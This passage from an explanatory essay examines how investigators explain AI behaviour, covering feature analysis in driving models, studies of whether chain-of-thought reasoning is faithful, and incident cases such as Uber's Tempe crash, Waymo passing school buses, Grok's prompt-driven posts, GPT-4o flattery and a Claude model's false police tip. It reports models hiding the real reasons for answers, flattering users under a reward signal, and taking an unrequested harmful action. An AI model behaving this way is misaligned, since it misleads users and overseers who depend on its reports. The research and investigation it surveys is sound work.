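Features that respond to a car ahead influenced every part of the score, including the part for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the data, in which a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. This is very similar to the brake lights example, but here the researchers found the link inside the network, without waiting for it to cause a mistake.

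They also found a feature with a harmful influence on several parts of the score, and two others closely related to it. They set all three to zero in every scene and measured the driving again. A score of 1 would be perfect:

| | With the autoencoder | With three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Keeping to the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
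| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time before a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Part of the overall gain of 0.096 only makes up for the drop in score that the autoencoder caused. Compared with the original model, which scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, the improvement is 0.069. The car also took more cautious paths and made less progress, so whether it drove better depends partly on how much weight people give to progress.

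The improvement may not have come from the meaning of these three features. Motzkus and Bernhard trained several autoencoders for the same model, and one of the larger ones raised the score to 0.552 with no features suppressed. Small reconstruction errors can evidently improve the score by accident. The researchers do not report the natural comparison, which would be to suppress three other features.

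Reconstruction errors can do harm just as easily. One of the smaller autoencoders captured 98 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.418. The missing 2 per cent must have contained something the model needed to drive. An investigator using that autoencoder to explain a dangerous turn might miss the activity that caused it.

### From a tendency to a single action

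Most of these findings describe tendencies. For example, amplifying feature 137 leads to more braking, but this doesn't explain why a car braked, or failed to brake, in a particular scene. To explain that, an investigator has to find out which features were active in the scene and which of them changed the car's path.

Motzkus and Bernhard show what such an analysis might look like. In one scene where the model planned to drive straight on, they identified the four features most important to that path. Three responded to vehicles in front. The fourth, which responded to yellow road markings at left turns, was strongly active but counted against the chosen path. So the model's activity reflected the possibility of turning left, but driving straight on scored higher. This explanation seems sensible but remains uncertain, because the researchers named the features from example images and from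 maps of influential pixels, which they warn can be misleading, and they tested the effect of suppressing features over many scenes rather than in this one.

Naming features and neurons is a weak point throughout this work. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, which had little to do with the question. An automatically written description of what activates the neuron that promotes "John" doesn't mention that name. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that process images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to extract the final mechanism from each graph. Two experts could choose different names or groupings, and only an intervention can show whether the difference matters.

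*What Do They See?* measures how unstable explanations of single actions can be. The researchers ranked the objects in each scene by how far the planned path moved when each one was removed. The averages over many scenes made sense, at 0.48 metres for removing a traffic light and 0.35 metres for removing a car. But in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The model also generates its paths partly at random, and the ranking within a scene changed from run to run. Only about 40 per cent of the objects in the top three stayed there across three runs.

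The same study looked for traces of the missing objects inside the model, at the point where its language part passes information to the part that generates the path. In about 17 per cent of cases there was hardly any trace there, although the path changed more than usual, so the information must have taken another route. Investigators who find nothing in one place therefore can't conclude that the network failed to detect the object.

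None of these driving studies examined the software of a commercial robotaxi. Gagvani and colleagues used a single camera and recorded scenes, so their model's steering never affected the images it received next. Waymo's cars combine several learned components with a validation layer, so a mechanism found in one component might not explain what the car did. The evidence is better for language models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product when Anthropic traced it. Anthropic could do this because it had the model's parameters.

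Engineers at Waymo could in principle replay the sensor data recorded by the taxi on the Old Kent Road through the same version of the software. They would look for features that respond to approaching motorbikes and check whether these were active before the turn. If the features were only weakly active, the engineers could amplify them and see whether the planned path changed from turning to waiting. For comparison, they could amplify other features by the same amount. If the path changed to waiting only when they amplified the motorbike features, the weak response of those features would be a good explanation of the turn. The engineers would have to examine the training data to find out why the response was weak.

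## Whether a system's stated reasons explain what it did

Finding a mechanism inside a network requires access to its parameters, special tools and a lot of expert time. Some systems seem to offer an easier way, because they state reasons in words. Certain driving models write a sentence such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" before they produce a path. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If these texts were accurate, an investigator could read them to learn why a car turned or why a chatbot recommended mixing bleach with ammonia.

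Many researchers already treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation of what it did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 17 of 27 recent autonomous-systems papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, the network that brakes only in response to brake lights might output "Slowing for the red light". If the light is red, the sentence is convincing and true of the scene, but it gives the wrong cause, and the car might still drive through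 a red light when there is no vehicle in front of it.

A sentence can also name the right cause without influencing the car, like a passenger who comments correctly on someone else's driving. This can happen when a network derives the sentence and the path separately from the same image features, a design that the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found in some driving models. The sentence and the path are more closely connected in Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia. One part reads the camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, and writes a single sentence. A second part then generates the path and, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), has access to the first part's internal activity for the images and the motion as well as for the sentence. Information about a motorbike can therefore reach the path without passing through the sentence.

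### One scene with a strong and a weak coupling

Suppose such a model is waiting to turn right and writes "Wait for the oncoming motorbike." An experimenter replaces the sentence, leaves the images alone and lets the model generate a new path. Because any change of wording may shift the path a little, the experimenter also tries a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracts its effect. Blanking all the cameras shows how far the path moves when the model loses its view of the road. The distances below are invented averages between the old path and the new one:

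| Change | Strong coupling | Weak coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "Hold back, a motorbike is coming" | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Reversal: "The road is clear, so turn right" | 3.8 m; the car turns | 0.4 m; the car waits |
| Reversal minus paraphrase | 3.6 m | 0.2 m |
| The same as a share of blanking the cameras (4 m) | 90% | 5% |
| Motorbike erased from the images | New sentence, and the car turns | New sentence, but the car still waits |

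A car can still be safe when its stated reasons have little effect on its actions. After the sentence is reversed, the cameras still show the motorbike, so a car that ignores the false sentence and waits makes the safer choice. But something other than the sentence then made it wait, so an investigator can't assume that the original sentence explained why it waited either.

### What happened when researchers changed the sentence

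Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, carried out this kind of test on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 scenes from one dataset (DriveLM) and 349 driving events from another (PhysicalAI-AV), and made five kinds of edit:

- *Delete* removes the text.
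- *Filler* replaces it with meaningless dots of the same length.
- *Swap* inserts a decision from another scene.
- *Mistake* has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- *Negate* reverses the decision with a fixed template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on.

The table gives the average shift of the path in metres after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column gives the shift from blanking the cameras.

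| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
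| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it did. On average, deleting the text or replacing it with dots had 15.65 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed the decision had 3.26 per cent. The rewritten decision moved ORION's path no further than a paraphrase did.

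The content of the sentence mattered most in Alpamayo-1.5, where the same three edits had 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking. Alpamayo-R1 reacted about as strongly as Alpamayo-1.5 to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to swapped or negated ones. Manalu and colleagues describe R1 as the version without reinforcement learning, but Nvidia's paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports a reinforcement learning stage. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning explains the difference.

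Blanking every camera is an extreme change, so 19 per cent of its effect may not be small. Distance on the road is a better measure. In Alpamayo-1.5, negating the decision moved the end of the path by about 2 metres. At 10 metres per second, stopping instead of driving on changes a car's position by well over 10 metres within a few seconds. The coupling looks weak by this standard, although an average of 2 metres could include a few scenes in which the car followed the new sentence completely.

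### Erased objects and stated directions

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images for three of the models. They used software to erase the object given as the reason in the model's sentence, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. After they rejected edits with visible traces, 425 cases remained. Each model then produced a new sentence and a new path.

None of the new sentences implied that the erased object was still there, but the paths did not always match them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

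In a simpler test, they left the text and images alone and checked whether a car that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side:

| Model | Path matched the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

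The Alpamayo models' stated reasons predicted the direction of the car's path no better than chance. Part of the reason may be that "nudge left" describes a small movement within the lane, while the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left on a road that bends to the right still ends up on the right.

How well a model's words matched its path turned out to be quite different from how much they influenced it. AutoVLA's stated direction was usually correct, but rewriting its stated decision had little effect on the path. Its words and its path probably both follow from the images and the driving instruction. In Alpamayo-1.5, the words had more influence on the path but described its direction badly. Manalu and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving. That seems right for these four models, though they fail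 in different ways.

### Training a model with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, approached the problem through training. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes with written reasoning and trained versions of the same model on different parts of it. The scores below are from simulated driving over three seconds, and higher is better:

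| What the model received in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, and text giving the car's motion and route | 92.38 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.60 |
| Only the text about motion and route | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning, without the text about motion and route | 79.19 |

Training driving models to write reasons did not improve their driving, and neither did letting them see the road. Song and colleagues propose that these models plan mainly by extending the car's recent motion, and that the reasoning is a by-product. Rewarding the model for good plans through reinforcement learning did not change this. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, the planned manoeuvre reversed too. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote, correctly, that the car should go in the original direction.

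They also replaced the decision in the finished model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score barely changed, falling from 92.38 to 92.17. Manalu and colleagues don't mention this experiment in their account of the study.

A test that a blind model passes is weak evidence about reasoning. Over three seconds, carrying on as before is usually a good plan, and the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. Song and colleagues' result does not apply to all driving models, however. The four models that Manalu and colleagues tested did depend on their cameras, since blanking the cameras moved the models' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres.

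Unusual scenes are a harder test. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded properly to the hazard in its stated reasoning in 16.9 per cent of cases and in its path in 15.4 per cent, but it did both, with the two in agreement, in only 4.6 per cent. The researchers then trained their own model with rewards for consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the path, which raised the last figure to 7.6 per cent, or about two more scenes. On ordinary drives, the same training made 61.4 per cent of outputs consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent with rewards for path accuracy alone, but the paths became slightly less accurate.

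Rewards can also make the problem worse. Nvidia's researchers found that when they rewarded only the quality of the reasoning during training, the written reasoning improved, but the paths became less accurate and less consistent with it. Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfect consistency would not show that the stated reasons explain the path, because a model could write a consistent explanation while computing its path in some other way.

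A system's stated reasoning can strongly affect what it does, at least in robotics. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a simulated robot that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The researchers corrupted its instructions, which made it fail at many tasks, then gave it the reasoning it would have written with the correct instructions. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. In these tasks the robot could get its goal only from language, whereas a driving model can get most of what it needs from its cameras and its recent motion.

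### Hints that language models leave out

Researchers usually test language models by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B and the written reasoning never mentions the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. Models often fail this test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young tested twelve open models in 2026 and found rates of faithful reasoning from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

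Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed the hint test, but other tests often gave a different result. For one model and one type of hint, replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in 60 per cent of the failed cases, so the text had contributed to the answer. When its reasoning was sampled 16 times, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once. However, the small models never mentioned hints hidden in the question's formatting, however many attempts they made.

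Their most interesting test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, old reasoning) − p(without hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(without hint, new reasoning) − p(without hint, old reasoning)

where the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10 (invented figures), the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The hint had changed the reasoning, and the reasoning had changed the answer.

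This shows that such reasoning is not always added after the model has reached its answer. But the text still doesn't mention the professor, so it doesn't help a reader find out why the model chose B.

### When a task requires written reasoning

Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took correct chains of thought, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases for school mathematics, 22.3 per cent for general knowledge and 40.9 per cent for hard reasoning problems. The model apparently had other ways of reaching answers to easy problems and depended more on its written steps when the problem was difficult.

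METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found something similar in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers gave larger models, including Claude Opus 4, maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were simple, and others were puzzles the models could not solve without writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with these puzzles, the researchers found only three in which a model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

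The researchers also had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the solutions that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the solutions that hadn't. It did about as well with simple clues that the reasoning never acknowledged, presumably because a correct answer without a real derivation is suspicious. The prompt that made the models use the clues reliably may also have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

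### Uses that survive a failed test

The METR result shows that a model's text can be good evidence of what the model is doing even if it doesn't accurately explain why. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) draws the same distinction. A developer can use the text to detect cheating on a task if it looks different when the model cheats, even if it leaves out some causes of the model's answers. Monitoring is most promising for misconduct that requires planning, because the model is then likely to need to write out the steps.

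Explanations can also help people predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to decide cases and explain their decisions. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in slightly different cases, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations reduced prediction errors by between 11 and 37 per cent. A rise in accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, would be a 30 per cent reduction in errors. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

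However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation requested after the event deserves even less trust. A chatbot that has recommended mixing bleach with ammonia can produce a fluent reason for doing so, but that reason is a new output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that such explanations can differ between runs even when the input is identical. An investigator can treat the reason as a hypothesis to test. If the stated reason is a phrase in the user's question, the investigator can remove the phrase and run the question many times to see whether the bad advice becomes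 less frequent.

A driving model's sentence can serve the same purpose. Suppose the taxi on the Old Kent Road had run a model of this kind and written about an approaching motorbike just before it turned. That would be fairly good evidence that the network had detected the motorbike, because the sentences in Manalu and colleagues' experiment stopped mentioning objects that were no longer in the images. The investigator would then look for the fault in how the network chose its path. If the sentence didn't mention the motorbike, that would be much weaker evidence that the network had missed it, because a network can respond to something its text leaves out.

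## Cases in which investigators looked for the cause

Investigators of real incidents usually start by reading logs, comparing software versions, checking which instructions a system received and interviewing the people involved, rather than by examining the neural network itself. In the cases below, they traced the problem to design rules, system prompts, reward signals or a remote worker's wrong answer, and sometimes could give only a general description of what went wrong. The companies usually changed the system afterwards, and how it then behaved is evidence of whether they had found the cause.

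### What a repair can show

Engineers can best test an explanation with a repair that changes only the suspected cause. If correcting the mistyped 0.6 seconds makes the car wait in the same recorded scene, the typing error explains why it crossed. A filter for bleach and ammonia would stop the dangerous advice whatever had caused it, so its success would not help identify the cause.

Many repairs fall between these two. Engineers often release several changes together, so nobody can tell which one helped. They may also restore an earlier version, which confirms that something in the newer version was responsible but doesn't identify it. When a repair fails, the explanation may have been wrong, the repair may not have removed the cause, or a second cause may produce the same behaviour.

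### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's calculations in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a modular system that logged what each part passed to the next:

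| Seconds before impact | What the logs recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object; classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects it; classified as "other" and predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, at first predicted to stay still, then to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified as "other", partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
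| 1.2 | Classified as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; a warning sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |

The software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed. With only the latest position, it could not calculate the object's speed or direction, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but each new classification made the software disregard her earlier movement.

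NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design made no provision for that. Nobody had written a rule telling the car to ignore people who cross outside crosswalks.

Uber's engineers, by contrast, had deliberately written the one-second delay. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software held back emergency braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to react. They had also limited emergency braking to 7 metres per second squared. If braking at that rate could not prevent a collision, the car would only sound a warning and slow gradually.

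A rough calculation shows how much the delay contributed. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was some 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at a rate a over a distance d reduces a speed v to

√(v² − 2ad) = √(361 − 308) ≈ 7 metres per second

The car hit Herzberg at about 17 metres per second. Immediate braking at the permitted limit would therefore have made the collision much less violent without preventing it. A full stop from that speed takes about 26 metres, and the car was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected Herzberg. The poor predictions during those first four seconds probably mattered more than the delay in braking.

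The NTSB nevertheless named the operator first in its statement of probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road but was looking at her phone. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and weak supervision of operators, among other things. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's finding that the operator was "glancing away from the road for an extended period".

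Uber then revised the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is a good test because it puts the new software in the same situation. But Uber had made extensive changes, including to the one-second delay and the handling of earlier positions, so the result supports the explanation as a whole without showing how much each part contributed. The logs show that the learned part of the system alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but they don't show what in the sensor data caused each change.

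### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency was responding to media reports, including video from Atlanta of a Waymo taxi passing a bus while children were getting off.

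Waymo gave its explanation that December in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it filed with the regulator. The company had designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

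Neither factor was enough to cause this behaviour by itself. The courtesy feature had existed before without causing it, so engineers who inspected only that feature might have found nothing wrong. The timing supports Waymo's account. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then proceeded.

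The recall report gives less detail about how the software produced the behaviour. Waymo writes that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", which could describe a hand-written comparison of priorities or the output of a trained network. Waymo does not state whether the prediction method was learned, so the case can't be used as an example of learned behaviour going wrong. People did design the feature, so the incidents resulted partly from behaviour its makers wanted in other situations.

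Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It also included "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so even a complete fix would not alone have confirmed that the old priority was the cause.

The repair did not completely fix the problem. The Austin school district reported five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school...*. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but another incident occurred on 1 December, after all the cars had received it. The district concluded that the "programming changes did not resolve the issue". By then it had documented 19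 violations, and Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defect investigations, had asked Waymo whether it had developed an appropriate software fix.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents. Its preliminary account of one of them, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different sequence of events from the one in the recall. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

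The immediate cause was apparently a human agent's wrong answer, which the car followed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the agent's mistake doesn't explain why the software needed help with a bus that had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms, or why Waymo's design let one mistaken reply determine what the car did. Engineers could test the first point by replaying the camera recordings with small changes, and the second by replaying the scene with the answer "Yes". The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

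The incident also shows that an explanation can be right even if incidents continue after the repair based on it. Waymo may have been right about the cause of the autumn 2025 incidents and may have fixed that fault, even though a remote agent's mistake sent a car past a bus two months later. Other incidents after the repair may have had the original cause or a different one.

### What the later count can show

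On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, though NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will also examine what caused the later incidents.

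A majority of incidents after the repair doesn't show that the repair failed, because the two periods have very different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose the regulator had counted 10 incidents in the two months and 11 in the following year. Most incidents would have come after the repair, even though the monthly number would have fallen from five to about one. Without the actual figures and their dates, outsiders can't tell whether the repair reduced the problem.

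Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. How much that means depends on how frequent citations used to be. The company linked 12 of them to the original fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.65 a week. If citations arrive independently at a constant rate of k per week, the probability of seeing none in t weeks by luck is

e^(−kt)

At the old rate, the chance of none is 19 per cent over one week and 0.1 per cent over four. Going that many months without a citation would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed, even excluding the summer holidays, when few school buses run. It would be weaker evidence that the November repair was the cause, because Waymo's wording suggests that citations continued for some months afterwards. Waymo also counts citations, while the regulator counts incidents, not all of which lead to citations.

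In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman counts what seem to be two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that a problem is fixed. Publishing monthly counts of encounters with stopped school buses and of violations would do much to answer him.

### Construction zones and the words "and/or"

Waymo's explanation of a later problem was less specific. In April and May 2026, several of its cars drove into closed or partly closed sections of freeway. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones marking a lane closure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing with the regulator, attributes such events to the software wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

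In one of these faults, the software registers the construction zone but gives it too little weight against, for example, a fast vehicle behind. In the other, it doesn't register the zone at all. An investigator would have to find out which fault occurred in each car. The recall report doesn't do this or link the behaviour to any single update. The affected software goes back to March 2022.

The repair addresses both possibilities. It improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that cars are less likely to enter planned construction zones. Addressing both possibilities at once is sensible if the aim is to prevent accidents quickly, but investigators could not tell from the repair's success which fault was responsible. Earlier restrictions and operational changes, made after the April events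 in Phoenix, did not prevent the May events.

### Grok and the text of its system prompt

Investigators of a language model's behaviour can often start with its written instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. On 15 May, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early the previous day, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible.

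This is the clearest example here of an instruction that called for the behaviour. Whether the makers wanted it depends on who counts as a maker. The person who edited the prompt presumably did, but xAI said the change violated its policies and values. The unwanted replies stopped after the company removed the text, which supports its explanation. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see later changes.

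In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler over a period of about 16 hours. On 12 July, xAI said that an update to the code around the model had added outdated instructions to the prompt. Its engineers tested removing parts of the prompt to find out which lines contributed to the posts. They identified instructions not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post being answered, and to write an engaging reply as a human would.

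None of these lines called for praise of Hitler, so the behaviour was not programmed in the sense of being instructed, even though written instructions helped to cause it. Removing lines one at a time is a much better test than deleting the whole update, because it can separate harmful text from harmless text. But xAI published no figures from these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how strongly each line affected the replies.

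The company also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That claim is too strong. The company had evidently not retrained the model, but another model might have responded to the same lines with sarcasm at worst.

### Flattery and a new reward signal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days later. In an article of 2 May, the company said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

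A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the user ratings, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 + 0.4w and flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The honest reply has the higher total when w is below 0.4. Above that, training makes flattery more probable, although nobody removed the reward for honesty or wrote an instruction to flatter. The people who chose the weight might have wanted only to make the chatbot more useful.

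Restoring the earlier version ended the problem, which confirms that something in the update had caused it. But the restored version lacked the other changes as well as the user ratings, so the result doesn't show that the ratings were the cause. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train several versions that each left out one change. The company wrote only that each change may have played a part. Before the release, it had not tested specifically for flattery, and it had gone ahead although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

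### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation of a less harmful habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

The decisive clue was that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of replies but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern.

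OpenAI then examined the training by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs containing either word higher. This comparison is stronger evidence than a change in behaviour after an update, because it directly measures which outputs the reward scored higher.

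The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit spread further. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI proposes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model produces more replies of this kind.
3. Some of its replies become sample conversations for later training.
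4. The next round of training strengthens the habit, even where nobody asked for a playful style.

A search of the sample conversations for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The repairs support some parts of this account better than others. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. This confirms that many of the mentions came from conversations using that setting, but it doesn't test whether the reward caused the habit, because the model's parameters stayed the same. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality after its release, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. This increase would be expected if the habit had spread through training data, but another difference between the two models could also have caused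 it.

Training a model without the reward and the creature-filled conversations would be a better test. OpenAI removed both from its training, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the article gives no result for a later model. OpenAI meanwhile added an instruction to Codex to suppress the creatures. Like the filter for bleach and ammonia, such an instruction can work even if the explanation is wrong. The article also doesn't explain why the reward favoured goblins over the many other words that could suit a playful style.

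### A false tip to the police

Anthropic published several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved...* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October. They then found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

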